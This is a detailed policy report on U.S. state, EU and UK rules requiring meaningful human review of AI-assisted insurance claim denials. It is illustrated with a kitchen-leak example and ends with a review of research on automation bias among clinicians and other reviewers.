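Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. From January 2027, Utah's SB 319 will impose a similar duty on people who refuse advance approval for treatment, barring them from relying solely on "recommendations from any other source", which National Law Review reads as including AI.

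The words "any other source" also cover a nurse's advice or the result of a simple rule-based program, so an insurer couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that its software isn't AI. That could matter because Cigna denies that PxDx is even an algorithm.

Georgia's SB 444, which also takes effect in January 2027, has a weaker test. A "clinical peer", roughly a clinician qualified to judge the treatment, must participate in the review before AI can issue a refusal. Under the statute, as quoted by Mondaq, AI may not "supersede the judgment of such clinical peer". This protects a clinician who disagrees with the software. But if the clinician never forms a view, there is no judgement to supersede, and the insurer could argue that quickly approving the AI's refusal counts as participation.

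Texas went furthest with SB 815, in force since September 2025. It bars the companies and staff who review whether treatment is necessary from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, even in part. They may still use software for administrative support and fraud detection. Approving a system's recommended refusal in 40 seconds would almost certainly violate the law. A doctor who read the recommendation, studied the records carefully and then agreed might also violate it, because the recommendation could have formed part of the decision. The safest course for an insurer in Texas is not to show doctors recommended refusals.

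### What insurers must report about the reviewer

Some laws also give outsiders information about the review. Iowa's HF 2635, in force since July 2026, has a sole-basis rule and also requires that denials be explained in writing and that the treating provider be sent an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. Washington requires insurers to tell the patient and provider the reviewer's credentials, and to report each year the share of their denials made with the help of AI.

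A patient could use a reviewer's credentials to challenge a skin doctor's refusal to approve heart surgery, but credentials wouldn't reveal that a heart surgeon had spent 40 seconds on the file. A health insurance bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10241*, would require insurers to give the state data on how long a reviewer spends on each refusal before "signing off". Even with that data, the state would need to know whether the reviewer had worked on the case earlier.

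### Who could refuse a claim under Florida's HB 527

Hillary Cassel, a Republican member of the Florida House, sponsored HB 527, the most detailed of the property bills. It covered most types of insurance, including home and motor, as well as workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations. The House passed it 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee on 13 March, according to the bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). A companion Senate bill died in another committee the same day. The history records no Senate vote that would explain why HB 527 failed.

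Under the bill, only a "qualified human professional" could refuse all or part of a claim or reduce a payment. The bill defined this as someone who has authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny claims and "may exercise such authority over a particular claim". The homeowner's $13,600 would count as a partial refusal. Software could still approve claims in full and recommend refusals. The bill didn't cover delays or referrals for fraud investigation, so a fraud model could hold up a claim for weeks without triggering the rule.

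The definition requires legal authority but no particular experience. An adjuster in their first week could qualify to refuse the kitchen claim even if they had never seen a rotten cabinet. The words "a particular claim" might exclude an adjuster whose employer lets them decide only smaller claims, or one who has little authority because their manager forbids any departure from the software's answer.

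The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2025) used the same definition in a draft model law for other states. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that NCOIL based the model on a failed Florida proposal. That was probably the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025), an earlier bill with the same aim. Other states could therefore adopt the definition even though Florida has rejected it twice.

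### What the adjuster would have had to do

If AI had assisted in processing a claim, HB 527 would have required three things of the adjuster before any refusal or reduction:

1. Analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI system.
2. Review the accuracy of whatever the AI system had produced.
3. Determine that the claim, or part of it, wasn't payable under the policy, or that the payment should be lower.

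For the kitchen leak, the first step is to form a view on when the leak began. The adjuster could look at the homeowner's photographs, since AI didn't create them, and speak to the plumber. Reading the software's summary of the file wouldn't count as independent analysis. An insurer that bought the software to spare adjusters from reading long files would still need them to do much of that reading for every claim it refused.

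The second step is a check on the software. An adjuster who has already spoken to the plumber should notice if the summary omits the plumber's statement that the pipe had split that morning. But the bill didn't require the steps in this order. An adjuster could first read the recommendation to pay $9,400 and then look for evidence to support it, which would make the later analysis less independent in practice.

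The third step requires the adjuster to reach a conclusion under the policy. The adjuster has to decide whether the seepage exclusion applies to these cabinets, not just whether the software's output looks plausible.

An adjuster who approved the decision in 40 seconds with no earlier work would fail at the first step, but one who had inspected the kitchen the day before could pass, because the analysis would already be complete.

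The bill defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as recommendations that influence decisions. An earlier version also covered "algorithms", which the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis, describes as mathematical processes that use rules to give prescribed results. The House removed that term before passing the bill. An insurer using an old program like Colossus could cite the removal as evidence that legislators didn't mean to cover such programs. The claimant could reply that Colossus still meets the definition of AI because it recommends a value for the injury.

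### The records and the letter

The bill would have required the insurer to keep a record of the decision-maker's name, title, business address and identifying number, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for the refusal, including any information from the AI system. It didn't require the insurer to record when the adjuster first opened the file or how long the review took. If the adjuster approved the kitchen recommendation at 2:15 pm after a 40-second review, the required record would include the time of approval but not the length of the review.

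The homeowner would have received the adjuster's email address, phone number, business address and identifying number, but not their name. The first House committee to consider the bill had replaced the name with the number. Every denial letter would have had to state that AI wasn't the sole basis for the decision, so she couldn't have known from hers whether the insurer had used AI.

An insurer that used AI would also have had to describe that use in its claims-handling manual and explain how it complied with the bill. Florida already requires property insurers to keep a claims-handling manual, and the state can request a copy. The supervisor could compare the manual with a sample of files. If the manual allowed adjusters 30 minutes for each seepage refusal but one adjuster had signed 60 in an afternoon, the supervisor would have reason to doubt that the manual described actual practice.

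For workers' compensation insurers, the staff analysis lists fines of up to $2,500 per non-wilful violation and $20,000 per wilful one. Fines for violations arising from the same action are capped at $10,000 and $100,000 respectively. The bill set no separate fine for home and motor insurers, which would have faced the insurance code's general penalties, including fines, restitution and loss of their authority to do business.

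### The arguments over HB 527

The case for the bill is mainly about accountability. Refusing a claim can leave a family unable to repair its home, and the bill would have made one identifiable person responsible for that decision. That person would have had to examine the claim before the homeowner spent money on a lawyer, and a supervisor or court could have used the records to check the decision.

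Colorado's legislature made a wider argument in HB26-1139. It declared that AI systems "cannot comprehend the full breadth and depth of the human experience", including grief and disability, and that accountable clinicians should make the decisions. The point about human experience is fairly weak for a claim over kitchen cabinets damaged by a leak, since dating the leak requires evidence more than compassion, but accountability matters as much for a home claim as for a medical one.

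The business lobby Associated Industries of Florida opposed HB 527. Its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* argued that extra paperwork, disclosures and manual review would reduce AI's efficiency gains, slow claims and raise costs for Florida businesses. House staff couldn't estimate the cost.

If an insurer refuses or reduces 10,000 claims a year and the bill adds 20 minutes to each, the extra work comes to about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time adjusters. An insurer of that size could probably afford this. The burden would be heavier if each review required a visit. The bill also made no exception for small reductions, so a $30 disagreement over the price of paint would require the same three steps as the $13,600 for the cabinets.

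The cost would also have depended on what adjusters already do. If they already analyse each claim properly before refusing it, the bill would mostly have added records and a few lines to each letter. Manual review would have been a large new expense only for insurers whose adjusters did little of it, and those insurers' policyholders had the most to gain from the bill.

### New Jersey's narrower bill

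Chris Tully, a Democratic member of the New Jersey Assembly, introduced bill A5494 on 14 September 2026. According to *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026), it would prohibit home, motor and flood insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a claim, with a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. CollisionWeek describes the prohibition as narrow because it covers only the final decision in the claims process.

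An adjuster who approves a recommended refusal in 40 seconds would probably satisfy such a rule, since a person made the final decision. A claimant could argue that the AI made the decision and the adjuster only passed it on, but that argument would be hard to win without a duty of independent analysis. In the kitchen claim, the insurer might also say that it hadn't denied the claim at all, because it paid $9,400.

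Brodner (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* that a New Jersey Assembly committee advanced a bill on AI and insurance claims on 16 November. It was most likely A5494, which the Assembly had sent to the same committee in September. The committee's vote didn't make the bill law.

### Colorado's exemption for insurers

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, defines human review much more fully than either property bill. It covers important decisions in several fields, including "claims adjudication" in insurance. If AI materially influenced a decision that went against a consumer, the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review", which the business must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

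The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained in how to conduct the review, and consider the primary evidence. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output". The adjuster in the kitchen case would fail the requirement to consider the primary evidence, and almost certainly the last requirement.

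But insurers count as complying with SB 26-189 if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on external consumer data and unfair discrimination. The homeowner's insurer would probably qualify, even though the detailed regulation under that statute doesn't yet cover home insurance. An insurer that didn't qualify would only have to give notice and disclosures. Either way, the homeowner would have no right under SB 26-189 to have a person look at her cabinets again.

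The exemption may make sense for discrimination, because it spares insurers from following two sets of rules on the same subject. It makes less sense for human review, because a model that passes a discrimination test can still be wrong about a particular claim.

HB 527 would have required a person to analyse the claim before any refusal, whereas Colorado's SB 26-189 gives consumers a review afterwards if they ask for one. Reviewing only disputed decisions is cheaper, but it doesn't help policyholders who believe the refusal letter and don't ask for a review.

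### Adjuster licences and automated phone claims

HB 527 defined its reviewer as someone with the authority to adjust claims, which depends partly on the rules for licensing adjusters. Adjusters typically have to pass an exam or an approved course to get a licence, and may need further training to keep it. Many states license independent adjusters, who work for insurers as contractors, but exempt insurers' own employees. A law that required "a licensed adjuster" would need changes in a state that doesn't license the staff who decide most claims.

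A licence is also evidence only of general competence. It can't show that an adjuster who has studied exclusions applied one carefully to a particular claim.

Legislators had divided work between software and licensed people before the current AI laws. Insurance for mobile phones and other portable electronics produces many small, similar claims. Several states, following an NAIC guideline, let unlicensed staff collect information on these claims and enter it into an automated claims adjudication system. The guideline describes this as a preprogrammed computer system that can calculate and resolve a claim.

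Under this arrangement, a licensed adjuster or agent still supervises the staff who enter the data, usually no more than 25 of them. A licensed adjuster who is an officer of the business must also certify that the system meets the legal requirements. Licensed people therefore use their judgement mostly to approve the system, and do not have to consider each claim for a cracked screen.

This works reasonably well for phones because the claims depend on a few simple facts, such as whether the policy covered the phone, what happened to it and how much the customer must pay towards a replacement. An expert can inspect the program's rules and predict what it will do. If the program makes a mistake, the loss is also small.

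The kitchen leak has neither advantage, because its outcome depends on a disputed date and an error could cost the homeowner $13,600. An expert who certified the photograph model in January would also know little about how it behaved after an update in June. The phone exemption is therefore a poor precedent for letting software refuse larger claims, though it shows that legislators haven't always required a licensed person to decide.

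### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

No act of Congress or final court ruling appears to have displaced the state insurance laws on AI by November 2026. The main threat that year was to Colorado's general AI law, SB 26-189. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) reported in June that a pending federal lawsuit and unfinished rules were delaying its enforcement, but that the lawsuit did not affect HB26-1139. The delay matters little for insurance claims because most insurers already have the exemption.

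President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to override it. State insurance laws also have a protection that other AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally doesn't override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal AI law that never mentioned insurers might therefore leave these rules in place.

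Older federal laws limit the state health rules far more. Medicare Advantage patients depend on the CMS rule because federal standards override most state laws for their plans. ERISA prevents states from regulating self-insured employer plans, in which the employer pays for care itself and often hires an insurer only to process the claims. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* notes that Illinois left these plans out of its new law on downcoding. An employee in such a plan might therefore have no right to a doctor's review under state law, even if the same insurer must provide one to someone in the same state who bought her own policy.

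Florida's legislature could pass HB 527 again for home insurance without conflicting with ERISA or Medicare, because neither applies to an ordinary home policy.

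## How do European and British rules define meaningful human involvement?

European data protection law also has a sole-basis rule, which applies to almost any organisation that makes important decisions about people, so it can cover home and motor claims as well as health claims. Britain kept the rule when it left the European Union but relaxed it in 2026, and the British test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Neither law sets a minimum time for an adjuster to spend on a file, but regulators in both places have explained why a person's click may not be enough.

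### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, listed three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree. Withholding $13,600 that an insurer may owe under a policy would probably meet the last condition.

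The court described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", so it protects a claimant even if she hasn't objected. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

Under the GDPR's three exceptions, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A home insurer might invoke the contract exception, since paying claims is the purpose of the contract. But it would have to show that refusing a claim without human involvement was necessary, which is difficult because insurers have always had staff to make that decision. An insurer cannot use the exception against a driver who claims on someone else's liability policy, because that driver has no contract with the insurer.

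An insurer that relies on contract or consent must let the claimant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which makes up most of what an injury-valuation program uses. Software may use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

Article 22 applies more clearly to a fraud score than to the kitchen model. A fraud score evaluates the claimant's reliability or behaviour, which the GDPR calls profiling, whereas the kitchen model evaluates cabinets. The homeowner could argue that photographs filed under her name are personal data, and that Article 22 covers automated processing in general, "including profiling". Her insurer could point to the GDPR's preamble, which says the restricted decisions are those "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The SCHUFA ruling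 doesn't resolve this, because a credit score is plainly about a person.

### More than a token gesture

In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo quotes them. They rejected a literal reading of the word "solely" in Article 22, under which an insurer could avoid the article by having an employee click "approve".

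The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, summarised the European guidance and its own in 2019. Reviewers must check, weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and shouldn't "routinely" apply it. They also need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

Approval by an adjuster who has only one of those qualities would not satisfy the guidance. A trainee may have permission to reject a finding of seepage but not know what old rot looks like. An experienced adjuster may recognise fresh rot but face the kind of discipline that the Humana plaintiffs allege.

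The meaning of "routinely" is less clear. The guidance seems to be aimed at adjusters who agree with the software out of habit, rather than at an adjuster who reads every file and agrees 95 times in 100.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors it had used and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. A company that sells fraud scores to insurers could also argue that its customers make the decisions.

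A German court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held in December 2023 that it could, and its reasoning went as follows:

1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA's system produced the score automatically, by profiling. The score therefore rested solely on automated processing.
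3. The score significantly affected OQ, because lenders drew "strongly" on such scores. The German court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".
4. Producing the score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, and Article 22 prohibited it unless an exception applied.

The second step matters most for sign-off. The court looked for human involvement in making the score and found none, and the bank employee's later involvement didn't count. The court considered that employee's behaviour only at the third step, as evidence of how much influence the score had.

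The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its scoring, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

Under the ruling, not every score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how the bank used the scores. If the bank had often lent to people with poor scores, the third step would have failed.

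### Fraud scores and valuations that adjusters nearly always follow

The nearest equivalent in insurance would be an outside company that scores claimants for fraud and sells the scores to insurers. If insurers almost always refused claims above a certain score, the score could itself count as the automated decision, even if an adjuster signed each refusal. The scoring company would then need to qualify for one of the three exceptions. A vendor's injury valuation might also count as an automated decision if adjusters nearly always offered that figure.

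The argument is weaker when an insurer runs the model itself. The CJEU stressed that its case involved three parties, and that the company that could give the explanation was not the one that refused the loan. An insurer that runs its own model also holds the claim file, so a claimant can ask it about both. The claimant would probably have to argue instead that the adjuster played only a token part in the insurer's decision.

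Frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that adjusters draw strongly on it either. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 claims, and adjusters refuse 97 of them after finding forged invoices. The adjusters relied on the forgeries and used the score only to decide where to look. If they refused the same 97 without opening the files, they relied on the score. The CJEU didn't have to separate these situations, because the German court had already stated in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score. An insurer defending the 97 refusals would need to show what other evidence its adjusters had.

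### What the insurer must explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The CJEU interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). According to Rijo, the ruling means that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that if it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

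If Article 22 covered the kitchen claim, a letter saying that "our system analyses images for signs of long-term damage" would be too general. The homeowner would need to know what in her case pointed to old damage, such as dark staining along the base of the cabinets. She could then answer that the stain came from a spill two years earlier. An insurer would have trouble complying if its vendor wouldn't disclose those details.

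Because the right to this explanation applies to automated decisions, an insurer whose adjusters genuinely decide claims may owe less information about its model than one whose adjusters rubber-stamp the model's output. This is tolerable if the adjuster can give the homeowner their own reasons, but it also gives insurers a motive to overstate the adjuster's role.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers gave drivers ratings that were too low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the board that coordinates the EU's data protection authorities. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.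 The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. The French regulator, the CNIL, writes in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore offers little guidance on a reviewer who is present but does nothing useful.

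The Uber case is more relevant to fraud referrals. Temporarily suspending drivers on suspicion was enough to break the rule, so an insurer can't assume that a fraud flag is harmless because it only delays payment. The comparison depends on how much the delay harms the claimant. Uber's drivers lost income while their accounts were suspended, and a family that can't repair its only kitchen for two months has a better argument than someone waiting for a new bumper.

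SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and Uber were all disputes outside insurance, so they apply to claims only by analogy.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

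A claims tool built to this standard might show the photographs next to the finding of seepage, warn that the model can't assess what is behind the cabinets, and make rejecting the finding as easy as approving it. An adjuster could still approve everything in 40 seconds, because Article 14 is mostly about what the overseer is able to do, and knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it.

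The only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list concern life and health cover, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a tool that only assesses home or motor claims. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to life and health pricing, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. For claims, the human oversight that EIOPA expects under existing insurance law matters more than Article 14.

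### Britain's statutory test

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

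The Act wrote into statute what regulators had long said about token review, but it also made automation easier. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing a shift from prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British insurer may let software refuse a home claim on its own. If the refusal is a significant decision based on personal data, the insurer must tell the claimant about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

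Under this system, nominal review leaves the claimant worse off than open automation would. An insurer that openly automates its decisions has to offer her a human review afterwards. An insurer that wrongly believes its adjusters are meaningfully involved will probably not offer one, and that failure breaks the law.

The rules are stricter for injury claims because they involve health data. The Act still prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated and based even partly on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented, or a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in it. If an adjuster rubber-stamps a program's refusal of a neck injury claim, the insurer may have automated a decision that it had no right to automate.

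Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that treat particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to decide whether fairly light review of small motor claims counts.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

In March 2026, the ICO, which became the Information Commission that September, published draft guidance on the new test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and take into account the data and factors behind it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did. The draft lists the "provision or denial of insurance" among the effects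 that can make a decision significant.

An adjuster who hasn't worked on the claim before and spends 40 seconds on the kitchen recommendation may well have the authority to change it. But they haven't looked at the photographs or spoken to the plumber, so they haven't taken the relevant facts into account.

The ICO wants these criteria met for every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough. An insurer that has experts recheck 5% of its refusals may learn a lot about its model, but the other 95% are still automated decisions. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens before anyone makes a claim.

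If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and a machine applies that rule, however, the ICO's draft regards the choice as a human decision. An insurer could say the same about a rule that rejects any claim for a loss after the policy expired. This argument resembles the best defence of Cigna's PxDx system. It works for an expiry date but not for a model that estimates from a photograph how long a cabinet has been wet, because nobody has decided that in advance.

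The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". Courts would have to take a statutory code of practice into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect one to take effect before 2027.

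### Managers who only glanced at the red scores

The ICO's most useful evidence on nominal review comes from recruitment. For *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report, the regulator asked employers how they used software that scores job applicants. Most said the scores only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice many of those decisions were solely automated.

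One of the ICO's case studies, about hiring, resembles claims work. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager had the information and the authority, and had been instructed to use both.

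The same manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next. In recruitment, this pattern is bad for the people whom the software marks down, who most need a second look. It could easily recur in claims. An adjuster short of time might read a file carefully before paying $50,000, because a manager may ask about it, but approve a recommended refusal without opening the photographs. Averages across all the adjuster's work would hide this difference.

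The ICO's findings describe employers it engaged with and don't measure how often insurers do the same. They do show that a sensible written procedure is weak evidence of what people do when they have too many files.

### Review after an automated refusal

British law distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) applies nearly the same standard to both. The person who intervenes needs authority, training and access to the original facts, and must also consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation normally has one month to respond to the request, and can take two more if the case is complex.

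The homeowner could therefore send in the plumber's invoice and have somebody read it. Merely rerunning the model on the same photographs wouldn't be a proper review. The ICO also suggests monitoring the results of these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may mean something is wrong with the system.

### The duty to handle claims fairly

Data protection law regulates how an insurer reaches its decision, so an insurer can comply with it and still be wrong about the cabinets. Rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British insurers treat their customers, deal more directly with the result. Insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly, and must not reject them unreasonably. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, they must also act in good faith towards retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

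These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision. If an insurer knows that its model often misclassifies recent water damage as old seepage, refusals based on that model cause foreseeable harm, even if customers who complain can get a human review. If the complaint fails, a homeowner can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can reassess the photographs and the plumber's invoice and order the insurer to pay.

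## Do people who review machine recommendations judge independently?

Laws that require independent judgement or meaningful involvement assume that an adjuster can read a recommendation and still form their own view of the claim. Experiments show that skilled people often reject bad recommendations, but also that a bad recommendation causes some of them to make errors they wouldn't have made alone. The size of this effect varies greatly between studies. Most of the studies tested doctors, so applying their results to adjusters takes care.

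### Three ways a recommendation can sway an adjuster

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. Suppose an adjuster who inspected the leaking kitchen without the software would value the claim at $20,000. If the same adjuster saw the recommended $9,400 first, they might allow for the plumber's account, add something for the cabinets and settle on $13,000. The insurer would record this as an override, but the homeowner would still be $7,000 worse off because of the recommendation.

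Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can affect yes-or-no decisions as well as amounts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, such as applying the seepage exclusion when a photograph shows a freshly split pipe. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as not phoning the plumber because the summary didn't mention the plumber.

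Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. To reject the $9,400, the adjuster may have to build a new estimate, write a note and persuade a manager, while approving it takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Disagreeing is also riskier for the adjuster, who is solely responsible for an override that turns out to be too generous but can blame the software for a mistaken recommendation they approved.

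All this can happen in an office where nobody minds how often adjusters disagree with the machine. Workplace pressure is a separate problem. An adjuster with a target of 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and may sign a recommendation that they know is doubtful. An adjuster who fears discipline for deviating may do the same. One of the lawsuits Schwarcz describes alleges that reviewers using nH Predict faced such discipline. These adjusters may have judged the claim well but can't act on their judgement. Teaching them about bias wouldn't help, but lowering the target might.

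### What reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong

The starkest results come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard diagnostic category. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

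Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with working alone, because part of each drop reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. The AI product was also simulated, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

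*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals' decisions with a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Two recent studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting errors that were unlikely to have happened without the system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%) met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

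That 0.2% is a good result, but it is low partly because the AI was rarely wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in 120 of the observations, and the pathologists harmfully adopted the wrong answer in about one in ten of those. An insurer with an accurate model could get an equally reassuring overall figure, but the one-in-ten rate is the relevant one for a homeowner whose cabinets the model has misread.

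*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports favourable results, from a trial with real patients. The researchers found no detectable systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of other doctors. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although a comparison of whole notes could miss a handful of copied mistakes.

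People can also distrust a machine too much. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians sometimes trusted incorrect outputs (over-reliance) and sometimes rejected correct ones (undue distrust). With a model that only reasoned in text, over-reliance was 27.4%, based on 67 cases, and undue distrust was 52.9%, based on 37. Both problems were less severe with a model that used tools in a way the physicians could verify. An adjuster who rejects a sound estimate because they dislike the software isn't assessing the claim any better than one who approves everything.

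Reviewers outside medicine have also failed to notice when a whole system is skewed. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the recommendations whether or not the system was designed to be fair.

### Do people and AI do better together?

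*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were older predictive models rather than generative AI. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for decisions between fixed options, such as an adjuster's decision about whether an exclusion applies. For tasks such as writing, people with AI did better on average than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

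In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

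AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested were probably older than the ones insurers now buy. Still, the same pattern appeared even though the technology and nearly all of the evidence were different.

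*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues that fit the same pattern. Both used GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 handled patient-care tasks better but more slowly, and didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

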